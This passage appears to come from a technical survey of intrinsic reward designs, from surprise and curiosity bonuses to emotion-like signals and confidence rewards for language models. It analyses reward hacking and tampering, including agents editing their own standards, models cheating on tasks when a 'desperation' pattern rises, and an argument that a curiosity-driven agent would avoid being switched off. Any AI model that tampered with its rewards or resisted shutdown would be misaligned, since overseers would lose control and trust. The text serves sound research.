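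This objection is best known from debates about the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their surprise low. Friston and his defenders reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Animals have evolved a strong expectation of being fed and warm, so an animal starving in a dark room would find its state very surprising.

This reply rescues the theory by adding set points. Suppose an agent permanently expects its temperature x to be normally distributed around 37 °C, with standard deviation σ. Its surprise is then

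−log p(x) = (x − 37)²/(2σ²) + constant

which is a squared drive like Keramati and Gutkin's. The agent leaves the dark room when it gets cold, but only because somebody, or evolution, fixed the 37. If the agent can learn new expectations, it may come to expect being cold, which has the same effect as moving the set point.

Defenders also reply that in an unstable world a dark room may not stay dark and quiet, so an agent has to work to keep things predictable. Glen Berseth and colleagues trained surprise-avoiding agents on *Tetris*, where a neglected board soon becomes chaotic, and the agents learned to clear rows without any reward for doing so. Avoiding surprise can therefore produce useful behaviour, but this result depends on the agent having no quiet place to go.

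Penalizing unfamiliarity can also protect an external reward from being exploited. One way to improve a language model's output is to generate many answers and keep the one that a trained grader scores highest, but the grader may overrate a strange answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the distillation error as a penalty on unfamiliar answers and reports that this can reduce such reward hacking. The penalty only affects the choice among answers already generated, so the model can't retreat to a dark room to avoid unfamiliar input.

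### Tampering or a badly chosen target?

An agent watching a noisy television has not tampered with anything. The static really is unpredictable, and the program rewards prediction error as its designer wrote it. The designer wanted the agent to learn but rewarded it for wrong predictions. The dark room is similar because it really is predictable. In both cases, a badly chosen target causes reward hacking.

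The same targets can also give an agent a reason to tamper with its inputs. A robot rewarded for avoiding surprise could tape over its camera, and one rewarded for surprise could loosen the camera's cable so that the picture flickers. Rewarding true learning progress would remove the motive for either, since the robot can't learn anything from a black picture or random flicker.

Progress rewards have another weakness, because the agent's model is part of the reward calculation. In the corridor example, the agent can earn at most 1 bit of progress in total. If it could erase what its model had learned, it could earn almost 1 bit again each time. The program could prevent this by subtracting reward whenever the model got worse, just as a homeostatic reward has to count increases in drive. An agent normally can't erase its model directly, but it chooses the data the model trains on, and neural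 networks often forget what they haven't seen recently.

### What a seeker of knowledge wants

Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker has no reason to use the delusion box because the box's output carries no information about θ in the earlier formula. Filling the box with random numbers would not change this, since they would increase surprise but not information. An agent rewarded for surprise, however, would have a good reason to use the box as its own noisy television.

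This resistance to self-deception depends on the agent measuring information correctly. Elmoznino and colleagues' proof suggests that practical versions will make mistakes, and a capable agent might find observations that its measure overvalues.

Even a perfect measure would not make the agent useful. The agent gets the same reward for information about θ whether or not anybody needs it. Once a delivery robot knows its route well, it learns more from opening the parcels than from delivering them. The reward also does not rule out experiments that hurt people, because their reactions are part of the world the agent is learning about. The reward has no set point, so the agent always has a reason to seek more information, and probably better instruments and more computing power to help it do so.

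Game-playing agents show mild versions of these problems. Once the distillation agent had collected all the rewards it could get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations were novel to the agent because they are hard to reach and survive. The agents in the study of 54 environments learned to avoid dying without being rewarded for surviving, because death sent them back to the familiar start of the game. By the same logic, an agent that understood its off switch would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it learns nothing while off.

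### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers, but the model tends to settle early on a few ways of solving them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists novelty bonuses among the main remedies. These bonuses encourage the model to depart from its usual methods, while rewards for confidence reinforce those methods. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines the two, adding a curiosity bonus to a reward for consistent reasoning because the model's answers would otherwise become too similar.

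Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for text that it considers unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

where each probability depends on the question and the tokens so far. A model could easily raise this number by writing nonsense, so they limit its effect:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

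Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size and ω is a weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, the bonus can raise the reward for a correct answer from 1 to at most 1.25, and for a wrong answer from −1 to at most −0.75.

The bonus raised a small model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. When the researchers kept ω constant, the score stayed at 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then removed it abruptly.

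In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found that a novelty bonus could do harm. They computed the bonus by applying random network distillation to a language model's internal activations. When they gave it to every answer, training became unstable because the model could earn reward for "novel garbage". When they gave it only to correct answers, adding it directly to training still slightly lowered mathematics scores compared with training on correctness alone. It also left the model with weaker general abilities than it had before training. They argue that this happens because a mathematics reward covers only a narrow part of what the model knows, so it cannot detect or repair damage elsewhere.

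Their solution was to train a separate "explorer" model with the bonus, keep only its correct, well-formed answers, and use the shortest one for each problem to teach a "student". The student then trained on correctness alone and never received the bonus. These are the average percentages of problems solved at the first attempt on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
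|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| Correctness reward | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| Correctness reward for four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| Correctness reward plus novelty bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

These results conflict less with those of Dai and colleagues than they appear to. Punjwani and Goldblum kept the weight of the direct bonus constant, and a constant weight brought no gain in Dai's experiments either, although the two teams used different bonuses and starting models. Both results suggest that a novelty bonus is most useful when developers remove it before the final stage of training. Separating the two models also limits the damage from reward hacking, because the student learns only from answers that pass an external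 check.

Researchers have also changed what counts as novel. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers that are unlikely under a frozen earlier copy of the model. The model being trained can't change this copy, so the standard stays fixed, but a style of reasoning can then keep earning reward after it has become routine for the model being trained. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes novelty from the model's internal representations to avoid the extra networks that prediction-error and distillation methods need.

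*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, objects to calling bonuses like Dai's "curiosity". A curious agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, whereas these bonuses measure how unusual the model's own text is. They are also easier to corrupt, because a language model can produce unlikely text at any time, while a robot rewarded for surprise has to find something surprising. In these experiments, the external check on the answer and the limits on the bonus guard against this.

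They consider WorldLLM closer to real curiosity. In this system, a language model keeps a set of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them as it observes the results of its actions. The system chooses actions using only intrinsic rewards based on these hypotheses. Prediction error worked better as a reward than learning progress, because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery, another of their examples, compares a model's belief in a scientific hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search for large changes in belief. The data can correct the model, but the measure of surprise still depends on the model reporting its beliefs accurately.

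## Emotion-like signals as a reward

Curiosity rewards depend only on how well the agent predicts events. Some engineers build rewards from several internal variables and call the results emotions. They use the word for a number that summarizes how events relate to the agent's needs, expectations or control over its surroundings. A delivery robot's "fear" might be a number that rises with every collision, and the program can calculate it whether or not the robot feels anything.

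### What the emotion does in the program

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers on agents with emotion-like signals. Designers mostly derive these signals from bodily drives, from the agent's model of its surroundings, or from its rewards and value estimates. They also use the same names for very different calculations. For example, one team measures "control" by the absence of obstacles, and another by the ratio of successes to failures. If we know only that a reward includes "control", we can therefore predict little about what the agent will do to raise it.

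The emotion can enter the program at several points:

| Use of the emotion | Example from the survey |
|---|---|
| Reward | A robot receives positive emotion as its reward |
| Part of the agent's state | The social robot Maggie learns separate action values for when it is afraid |
| Learning settings | Fear lowers the discount factor, so the agent gives less weight to later rewards |
| Choice of action | Frustration makes the agent switch to a different behaviour |
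| Display only | A robot shows its emotion through gestures, voice and facial expression |

Only the first use gives the agent a direct reason to inflate the emotion. In the next three, the emotion affects reward only through the agent's later actions, as the delivery robot's street map does, so inflating it doesn't raise reward by itself. Displaying an emotion also gives the robot no reason to inflate it, unless people reward the robot for looking happy.

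### Turning appraisals into reward

Psychologists use "appraisal" for a person's evaluation of what an event means for them. According to appraisal theory, people become angry when they judge that somebody has harmed their goals and that they have some power to respond. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned four appraisals into rewards. In the survey's notation, the agent receives

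reward = task reward + φ₁ × novelty + φ₂ × control + φ₃ × relevance + φ₄ × valence

where the weights φ set how much each appraisal counts. Relevance is 1/(1 + d), where d is the agent's own estimate of its distance from the goal. Novelty and control both depend on how often the agent has visited a place, but in opposite directions.

Suppose a robot that has not yet delivered its parcel can enter either a new street, nine steps from the address, or one it has visited nine times, a single step away. With n for the number of visits, simple formulas would be 1/(1 + n) for novelty and n/(1 + n) for control:

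| Appraisal | High when | New street | Familiar street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The agent has rarely been there | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Control | The agent has often been there | 0 | 0.9 |
| Relevance | The goal seems near | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Valence | The reward is large compared with the estimated value | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 1 on novelty and 0.5 on relevance, the new street earns a reward of 1.05 and the familiar one 0.35. Moving the weight of 1 from novelty to control changes the rewards to 0.05 and 1.15. So the weights determine whether the robot explores or keeps to what it knows.

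Sequeira and colleagues used a search to choose the weights that scored best on the designer's own measure of success, much as Singh and colleagues did with food and novelty. Agents with appraisal rewards achieved higher average rewards than agents without them, but Moerland and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven because only the appraisal agents had an estimate of the distance to the goal. The survey also found no case of researchers reproducing another team's test scenario.

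In later work, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did not choose the appraisals in advance. They started with a population of reward functions built from basic quantities, such as visit counts and value estimates. They scored each by how much prey its agent caught in a small grid world, kept the best and recombined or altered the others. Five signals emerged:

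- the estimated task reward of an action
- its estimated long-term value
- how good it was compared with the best action available
- how predictable its result was
- how familiar the state was

Combinations of these signals also guided agents better than the task reward alone in larger worlds modelled on the game *Pac-Man*. This is some evidence that the signals are useful beyond the worlds in which they emerged. But the researchers searched for new weights in the *Pac-Man* worlds, so they did not show that a single reward function with fixed weights works in both settings. They also judged the signals' resemblance to human appraisals only after the signals had emerged.

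Appraisal rewards usually depend on the current level of an appraisal rather than its change, which allows reward hacking. A robot that stops one step short of the address earns 0.5 for relevance at every step it waits there. If the program instead rewarded increases in relevance and penalized decreases, moving from nine steps away to one would earn 0.4 in total, and waiting there would earn nothing more. A search that scores agents by completed deliveries would reject weights that led to loitering, but it can't reject a trick that becomes possible only after the search has ended.

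### When the feeling is a person's

In a driving simulator, McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a reward based on human stress. Four people each drove through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. Under stress, the body diverts blood from the extremities, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks, often before a collision. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 for high stress to 1 for calm. A simulated car then learned from

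reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

where λ is between 0 and 1. The researchers tried three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, a suitable mixture produced faster learning than the task reward alone, with values of λ around 0.25 working best. The mixture also did better on the speed task than one that replaced predicted calm with a reward for distance from the nearest wall. So the network had probably learned more than how close the walls were.

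When the task reward had too little weight, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Suppose driving at full speed gives a task reward of 1 and a predicted calm of 0.7, while barely moving gives 0 and 0.9. If the task reward has weight λ = 0.25 and calm has weight 1 − λ, the total reward is 0.775 for full speed and 0.675 for barely moving. At λ = 0.1, it is 0.73 for full speed and 0.81 for barely moving.

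McDuff and Kapoor call this reward intrinsic, but it is externally specified, because it is based on the drivers' stress rather than any state of the car. It measures how a person would probably react to the scene in front of the camera. The car can't change the drivers' recorded pulses, but it does influence the camera's view. If it could cover the lens, it might find an image that the network wrongly rates as calm. The experiment did not test this because the simulated car could only steer. *Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) applies the same approach to positive feelings, using a reward trained on people's spontaneous smiles.

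Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that an AI system can share people's values only if it models their feelings and the bodily states behind them. They propose that the brain's reward measures movement towards better internal states, much as the worm *C. elegans* follows a smell towards food. The worm's signal is the rate of change of the logarithm of the smell's concentration, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. They support the proposal with earlier research on the worm and have not trained an agent on such a reward. The proposal also leaves the tampering problem open, because a system rewarded for people's predicted feelings could gain by manipulating either the people or the prediction.

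### Habituation and comparison

People soon get used to good fortune and judge what they have against what they hoped for. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built both habits into a reward:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward, Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and ρ is its aspiration level, a fixed standard that the designer sets. The second term produces habituation, because Q rises as the agent gets used to a reward. The third term compares every reward with ρ.

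The agents looked for food worth 1 point per step in a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The researchers searched for the best settings for each kind of agent and counted the task reward it collected over its lifetime:

| Environment | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching the food moves the agent somewhere else | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
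| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it steers the agent away from empty cells it has already visited. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty cell gives a reward of −0.95, while unvisited cells still have an estimated value of 0. The agent therefore keeps moving to new cells until it finds food, which gives a reward of 0.05.

Both terms also help the agent stop returning to a cell once the food there has gone. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that receives only the task reward learns to value the food cell at 100, and takes a long time to unlearn this when the food moves. With comparison, the value settles at 5, and with habituation as well it settles at 1.04, so the agent goes elsewhere after finding no food a few times.

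Habituation has a less obvious cost, which appears when we rearrange the learning rule. For an agent with habituation only, the estimates settle where

Q = w₂(r − Q) + γQ_next, or Q = (w₂r + γQ_next)/(1 + w₂)

The agent therefore behaves as though its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂). With w₂ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.495, and a reward ten steps away counts for less than 0.1 percent of an immediate one. This short-sightedness would weaken an agent's motive to spend a long time preparing to tamper, but also its motive to do long honest tasks. In the world with moving food, the best agent used a weight of only 0.1, which gives an effective discount factor of 0.9.

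Comparing rewards with a fixed aspiration level can affect how an agent learns, but in a task without an end it does not change which policy is best. This is because the comparison subtracts the same amount from every reward, and *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) points out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best actions unchanged.

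Comparison can still impair learning. In a 13 × 13 grid, agents with comparison alone collected an average of 103 points, while agents that also habituated collected 130. In a simplified version, Dubey and colleagues found an agent that took three steps to reach food in the next cell. Reaching the food always sent the agent back to the start, where it had fallen short of its aspirations so often that it had learned to avoid returning. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life raised the average in this version from 132 to 145.

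If we treat an agent's reward as its happiness, the most successful agents were moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but found little food. At an aspiration level of −0.1, for example, every empty cell gives a reward of 0.1, so the agent has little reason to look for anything better.

### Feeling better without doing better

None of the agents in these experiments could change its own standards or appraisals, so the claim that a more capable agent would do so is an inference from the formulas.

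The simplest way for an agent to inflate its reward is to lower its aspiration level, ρ. Under the comparison reward, moving ρ from 0.9 to −0.1 adds 1 point to every step, and moving it to −1,000 adds about 1,000. This gain has no limit, whereas an agent that moves a homeostatic set point can at best remove its present drive. Changing ρ is reward-function tampering, and designers can lock ρ as they would a set point. They can't lock Q in the same way, because the agent's expectations must change for it to habituate.

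Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness shows what an agent could do with its expectations. They define happiness as

r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

where V is the agent's own estimate of the value of a state. In their example, a passenger gets a free drink just as the plane's engines fail. The drink is a reward, but the news lowers her expectations so much that she is unhappy. They prove that an agent that knows its world has an average happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out.

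An agent can stay happy by being permanently pessimistic. If rewards are never negative, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent values every state at −10, its happiness is the reward plus 1, which is always positive. Daswani and Leike note that such an agent would not act sensibly, since it values good and bad states equally.

They use happiness as a measure, not a reward. If a program did use it as a reward, an agent that could edit its expectations would have a better strategy than pessimism. It could value the room ahead at 10 and its current room at 0, walk through the door, and swap the two values before walking back. Each crossing would earn 9 points, even if both rooms were empty. With fixed values, the agent would lose 10 points on the return trip, which would cancel the gain.

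Reinterpreting events to raise the reward is a form of input tampering. Under the appraisal reward, an agent nine steps from its goal could raise its relevance score from 0.1 to 1 by changing its estimated position to the goal's. It has less reason to do this if it also needs that estimate to find its way, as with a shared camera.

An agent might also choose easy comparisons without altering its program. Suppose a robot's aspiration level is the average number of parcels that nearby robots deliver. A robot that delivers 10 parcels a day earns −10 at a depot where the average is 20, but 5 at a depot where the average is 5. It can raise its reward by moving to the slower depot or by getting in the other robots' way. Dubey and colleagues mention that agents could learn their aspirations from peers, but did not test this.

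### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models can also have emotion-like internal states that nobody designed as a reward. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found activation patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as desperation. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that such patterns may arise because training pushes models to act like a character with human traits.

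The desperation pattern grew stronger shortly before the model cheated on a task by taking a shortcut. When the researchers amplified it, the rate of cheating rose from 5 to 70 percent, and when they suppressed it, the rate fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the pattern influences reward hacking, but not that the model seeks or avoids the state as it would a reward or penalty.

Anthropic saw desperation rise in Claude Mythos Preview before reward hacking and fall once the model had found a shortcut, although another analysis of the same model found a different pattern. If the fall is typical, rewarding a model for low desperation would favour taking shortcuts, because cheating would reduce desperation just as an honest solution would.

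## Rewarding language models for confidence or for their own grades

Researchers can read a language model's confidence directly from its output, whereas they have to search its activations for signs of states such as desperation. Before it writes each token, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It is confident if it gives "Paris" a probability of 97 percent after "The capital of France is", and unsure if it spreads the probability over many tokens.

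In 2025, several teams began to use such numbers as rewards. Training on mathematics or code normally needs an answer key or a set of tests, which are expensive to produce and may not exist for the hardest problems. A confidence reward needs neither. A more direct approach is to have the model grade its own answer and use that grade as the reward. Both are internal-state rewards, but they fail in different ways.

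### Putting a number on confidence

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a single position in the text, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For an answer of T tokens, the entropy reward is

r = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)/T

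Intuitor, a method from 2025, uses a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. With V tokens in the vocabulary, self-certainty at one position is

C = −log V − (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_V)/V

and the reward is the average of C over the whole answer. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens and logarithms to base 2, the two measures compare as follows:

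| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −1.36 | 0.62 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.24 | 2.99 |

The entropy reward and self-certainty both rise as the model puts more of its probability on one token. The entropy reward can't exceed 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps rising as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero.

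Two other rewards use only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. One is the product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole answer. The other is the average of their logarithms, which is the negative of Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus. In the same year, researchers reported gains in mathematics from rewarding likely text and from rewarding unlikely text, although the curiosity bonus was added to a reward for correct answers.

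Test-time reinforcement learning, another method from 2025, counts answers instead. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt earns

r = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose eight attempts at a problem produce the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The four attempts that ended in 12 receive the reward. If the right answer is 15, the program has rewarded four wrong attempts and none of the right ones.

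None of these formulas refers to the right answer, so a model certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney earns as much as one equally certain that it is Canberra. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which entropy rewards can help. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and it must tend to be more confident when it is right.

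### Where the early gains came from

Small models often met these conditions well enough to improve quickly. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Intuitor's self-certainty reward, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 61.4 to 69.8 percent. Training on correct answers instead raised it to 72.0 percent. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on the entropy reward solved 16.6 percent of programming problems after 30 training steps, while the same model trained on real test results solved 15.4 percent after 100 steps.

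Some of this improvement had little to do with reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several small models on confidence rewards and saw scores rise for about 20 steps before they declined. For one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, they counted how many answers on MATH-500 were right and how many were in the format that the grading program required:

| Training steps | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
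|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps, the model was solving slightly fewer problems, but a grading program that accepts only the required format would count 28 more right answers because the model had learned to finish its answers properly. By step 40, it was clearly worse at mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues link the decline to a drop in words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. Models tend to be uncertain at those points, so a reward for low entropy discourages these words. In Qwen3-1.7B, another of the models, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The same rewards brought little or no gain to models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. This fits the table, because those models have fewer formatting mistakes to correct.

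### How training favours the favourite answer

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains both the gains and the decline by "sharpening", in which training makes the answers a model already prefers more probable. The paper works this out in detail for the majority vote.

At each step, the ideal update maximizes

expected reward − β × (distance from the previous policy)

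where β sets how strongly the program discourages large changes. The solution multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The majority answer has r = 1 and all others have r = 0, so if the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.72. Suppose the majority answer starts at 0.40 and the runner-up at 0.35:

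| Full steps | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. The model becomes much more reliable if the majority answer is right, but if the runner-up is right, it soon goes from solving the problem about a third of the time to almost never solving it.

In practice, each update covers only part of the full step, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes real progress. They tested these assumptions on four problems, drawing 1,024 attempts per step so that chance would hardly affect the vote. The majority answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the attempts. After 50 steps, each had at least 98.5 percent, and none had lost its lead.

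For the other confidence rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because it doesn't always give more reward to the more probable answer.

The proof also measures each change from the latest version of the model. If the penalty tied the model to its original version instead, the probability of the majority answer in the example would reach 0.64 and stay there. A penalty that strong would limit the harm from a wrong majority, but also the benefit from a right one. In practice the penalty can be far weaker. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.005, which multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰ in the formula for the majority vote, so the penalty hardly restrains the model.

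### Rise and collapse

He et al. compared five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, two versions of the entropy reward (one averaged over the whole vocabulary and one based on the tokens written), and the probability of the whole answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems.

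At first, training on the majority vote did as well as training on correct answers, or slightly better. Then the reward kept rising while the test scores fell. The researchers varied the main training settings for all five rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. In an extreme test, they fixed the majority answers at the start and made 1,024 updates towards them. The majority reward reached its maximum of 1, and scores on all three tests dropped to zero.

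They also ran training 25 times, each time on a single problem, using the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote as the reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model just became surer of the answer it already preferred.

The rewards failed in different ways, which partly follow from their formulas:

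- The probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35, but an answer of 100 tokens has one of about 0.00003.
- Both entropy rewards led to repetition. They average over the length of the answer, so the model can raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict, and text it has just written is very easy to predict.
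- Self-certainty and the majority vote declined more gradually. The majority vote looks only at final answers, so the model gains nothing by padding the text.

These patterns do not carry over reliably to other settings. When Jin and colleagues trained a model to write programs, its answers became shorter under all four confidence rewards, which were self-certainty, the two entropy rewards, and a reward for the gap between the two most likely tokens. Average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or less within 100 steps, while a model trained on real tests wrote about 5,300. When Ghimire and colleagues used self-certainty on mathematics, the answers became longer, because the model learned to add new, unrelated questions that it could answer confidently. A designer who knew only the formula could expect the model to find an easy way to be confident, but might not predict which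 one.

Like the noisy television, all of these failures come from a poor proxy rather than tampering, because a model that has become certain of a wrong answer has not faked its certainty. The majority vote is slightly harder to classify, because the model's own answers determine the answer key, so a model that replied "0" to every question would earn full reward. But the designers built the key that way, and the model can exploit it without interfering with anything.

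The collapse can be hard to notice without an answer key. Ghimire and colleagues found almost no correlation between the confidence rewards and true accuracy during training. Jin and colleagues found that after self-certainty training, the model had become more confident in both right and wrong programs. Training on confidence therefore weakens the link between confidence and correctness that made the reward useful.

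Researchers disagree about which models benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model must start with high entropy to benefit. They blended a base model with its instruction-trained version in different proportions, and the higher-entropy blends generally improved more. He and colleagues object that base models start with higher entropy than their further-trained versions but collapse sooner. Both findings can be true, because Zhang and colleagues looked at the size of the early gain and He and colleagues looked at how long the model stayed stable. A base model with poorly formatted output may gain more at first by improving its formatting, then collapse sooner because it knows less.

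### Small datasets and unseen problems

A model can avoid collapse if it trains on very few problems. He and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training with random samples of different sizes, always for 600 steps. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they reran the smaller runs with three random seeds, the samples of 32 never caused collapse and the samples of 512 always did.

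Their explanation is that a model can become certain about 32 answers through small, local changes, but has to change its general way of answering to become certain about hundreds. Measurements partly support this. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had moved about half as far from its original version as it had after training on 512.

Most surprisingly, training the model on 32 problems that the researchers chose because its majority answer was wrong raised its scores on two competition tests, even though the model settled on those wrong answers. In an earlier test, training on single problems with mostly wrong answers had also led the model to solve two problems it had not trained on.

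This is weak evidence of learning. The two unseen problems were the same two that the model had gone from getting wrong to getting right when it trained on them directly, so its most confident attempts at them were already mostly right. Training the model to be more confident in general would be enough to bring out those answers. Such training is useful when a model knows more than its usual answers show, but it gives the model no new knowledge.

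He and colleagues recommend confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a model trains on the very questions it has to answer. With 40 competition problems, the majority-vote reward improved their model's scores on those problems and on another test, without collapse. When Jin and colleagues used 279 programming problems, answers began to shrink at around step 70 instead of almost at once, but the self-certainty reward still reduced the share of correct programs from 16 to 10 percent. The two results are compatible because 279 lies between the dataset sizes that He and colleagues found safe and unsafe, and the rewards and tasks were different. Still, a developer can't rely on a small dataset alone to prevent these failures.

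Training briefly on confidence and then switching to an external reward does not seem to help much either. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for another 40 steps on real tests. Switching at step 50 led to a score of 15.1 percent, about the same as training on tests from the beginning, while switching at step 105 led to only 12.0 percent. The early phase could still let a developer write fewer tests, if the developer ends it in time.

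Newer versions of the majority vote try to catch errors before they take hold. Yang and colleagues describe one method that ignores votes with weak agreement and another that intervenes when correct answers start disappearing from the vote. A third method adds a novelty bonus to keep the answers varied. All three depend on the model's own answers, so they can slow the spread of a shared mistake but can't independently detect it.

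### Collapse as a test of the model

He and colleagues propose using the collapse to estimate which of several models would benefit most from reinforcement learning on correct answers. Developers often want to know this, and the sure way to find out is to train them all that way. The researchers propose instead training each model on the majority vote and recording its Model Collapse Step, the step at which the accuracy of the reward drops below 1 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with the reward that correct answers would have given.

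They tried this on seven models from three families. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps under settings that speed up collapse. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The number of steps before collapse predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate over many attempts with its success rate on one. The seven runs used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for full training.

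The result makes sense if a model that is usually right when it is confident can sharpen for longer before errors outweigh the gains. But seven models are a small sample, and models from the same family tend to resemble each other. He and colleagues also say that the test needs no correct answers. That is true of the training, but by their own definition the test needs correct answers to show when the reward's accuracy falls below 1 percent.

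### Letting the model check its work

A model's reward can also come from its own judgment of whether its answer is correct, rather than from its confidence. He and colleagues tested this self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and that answer became its reward.

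Self-verification worked much better than an entropy reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit mistakes in its own checking, and the reward became less accurate. Its accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 percent, while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the model improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80. This version learned with both checking prompts the researchers tried, but the base model learned with only one.

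He and colleagues class this as an external reward, because whether a sum reaches its target doesn't depend on what the model believes. But the model does the grading, so the computation still happens inside it. The reward seems to have worked because the sums were easy to check, which may not be true of an essay or a long proof.

Ghimire and colleagues brought in a second model to do the checking. This checker, a process reward model, reads a solution step by step and judges the reasoning. They compared it with self-certainty, with training on correct answers, and with PRISM, their combination of checker and self-certainty. After six passes through the training problems, the models scored as follows, in percent:

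| Training reward | 3B model, GSM8K | 3B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
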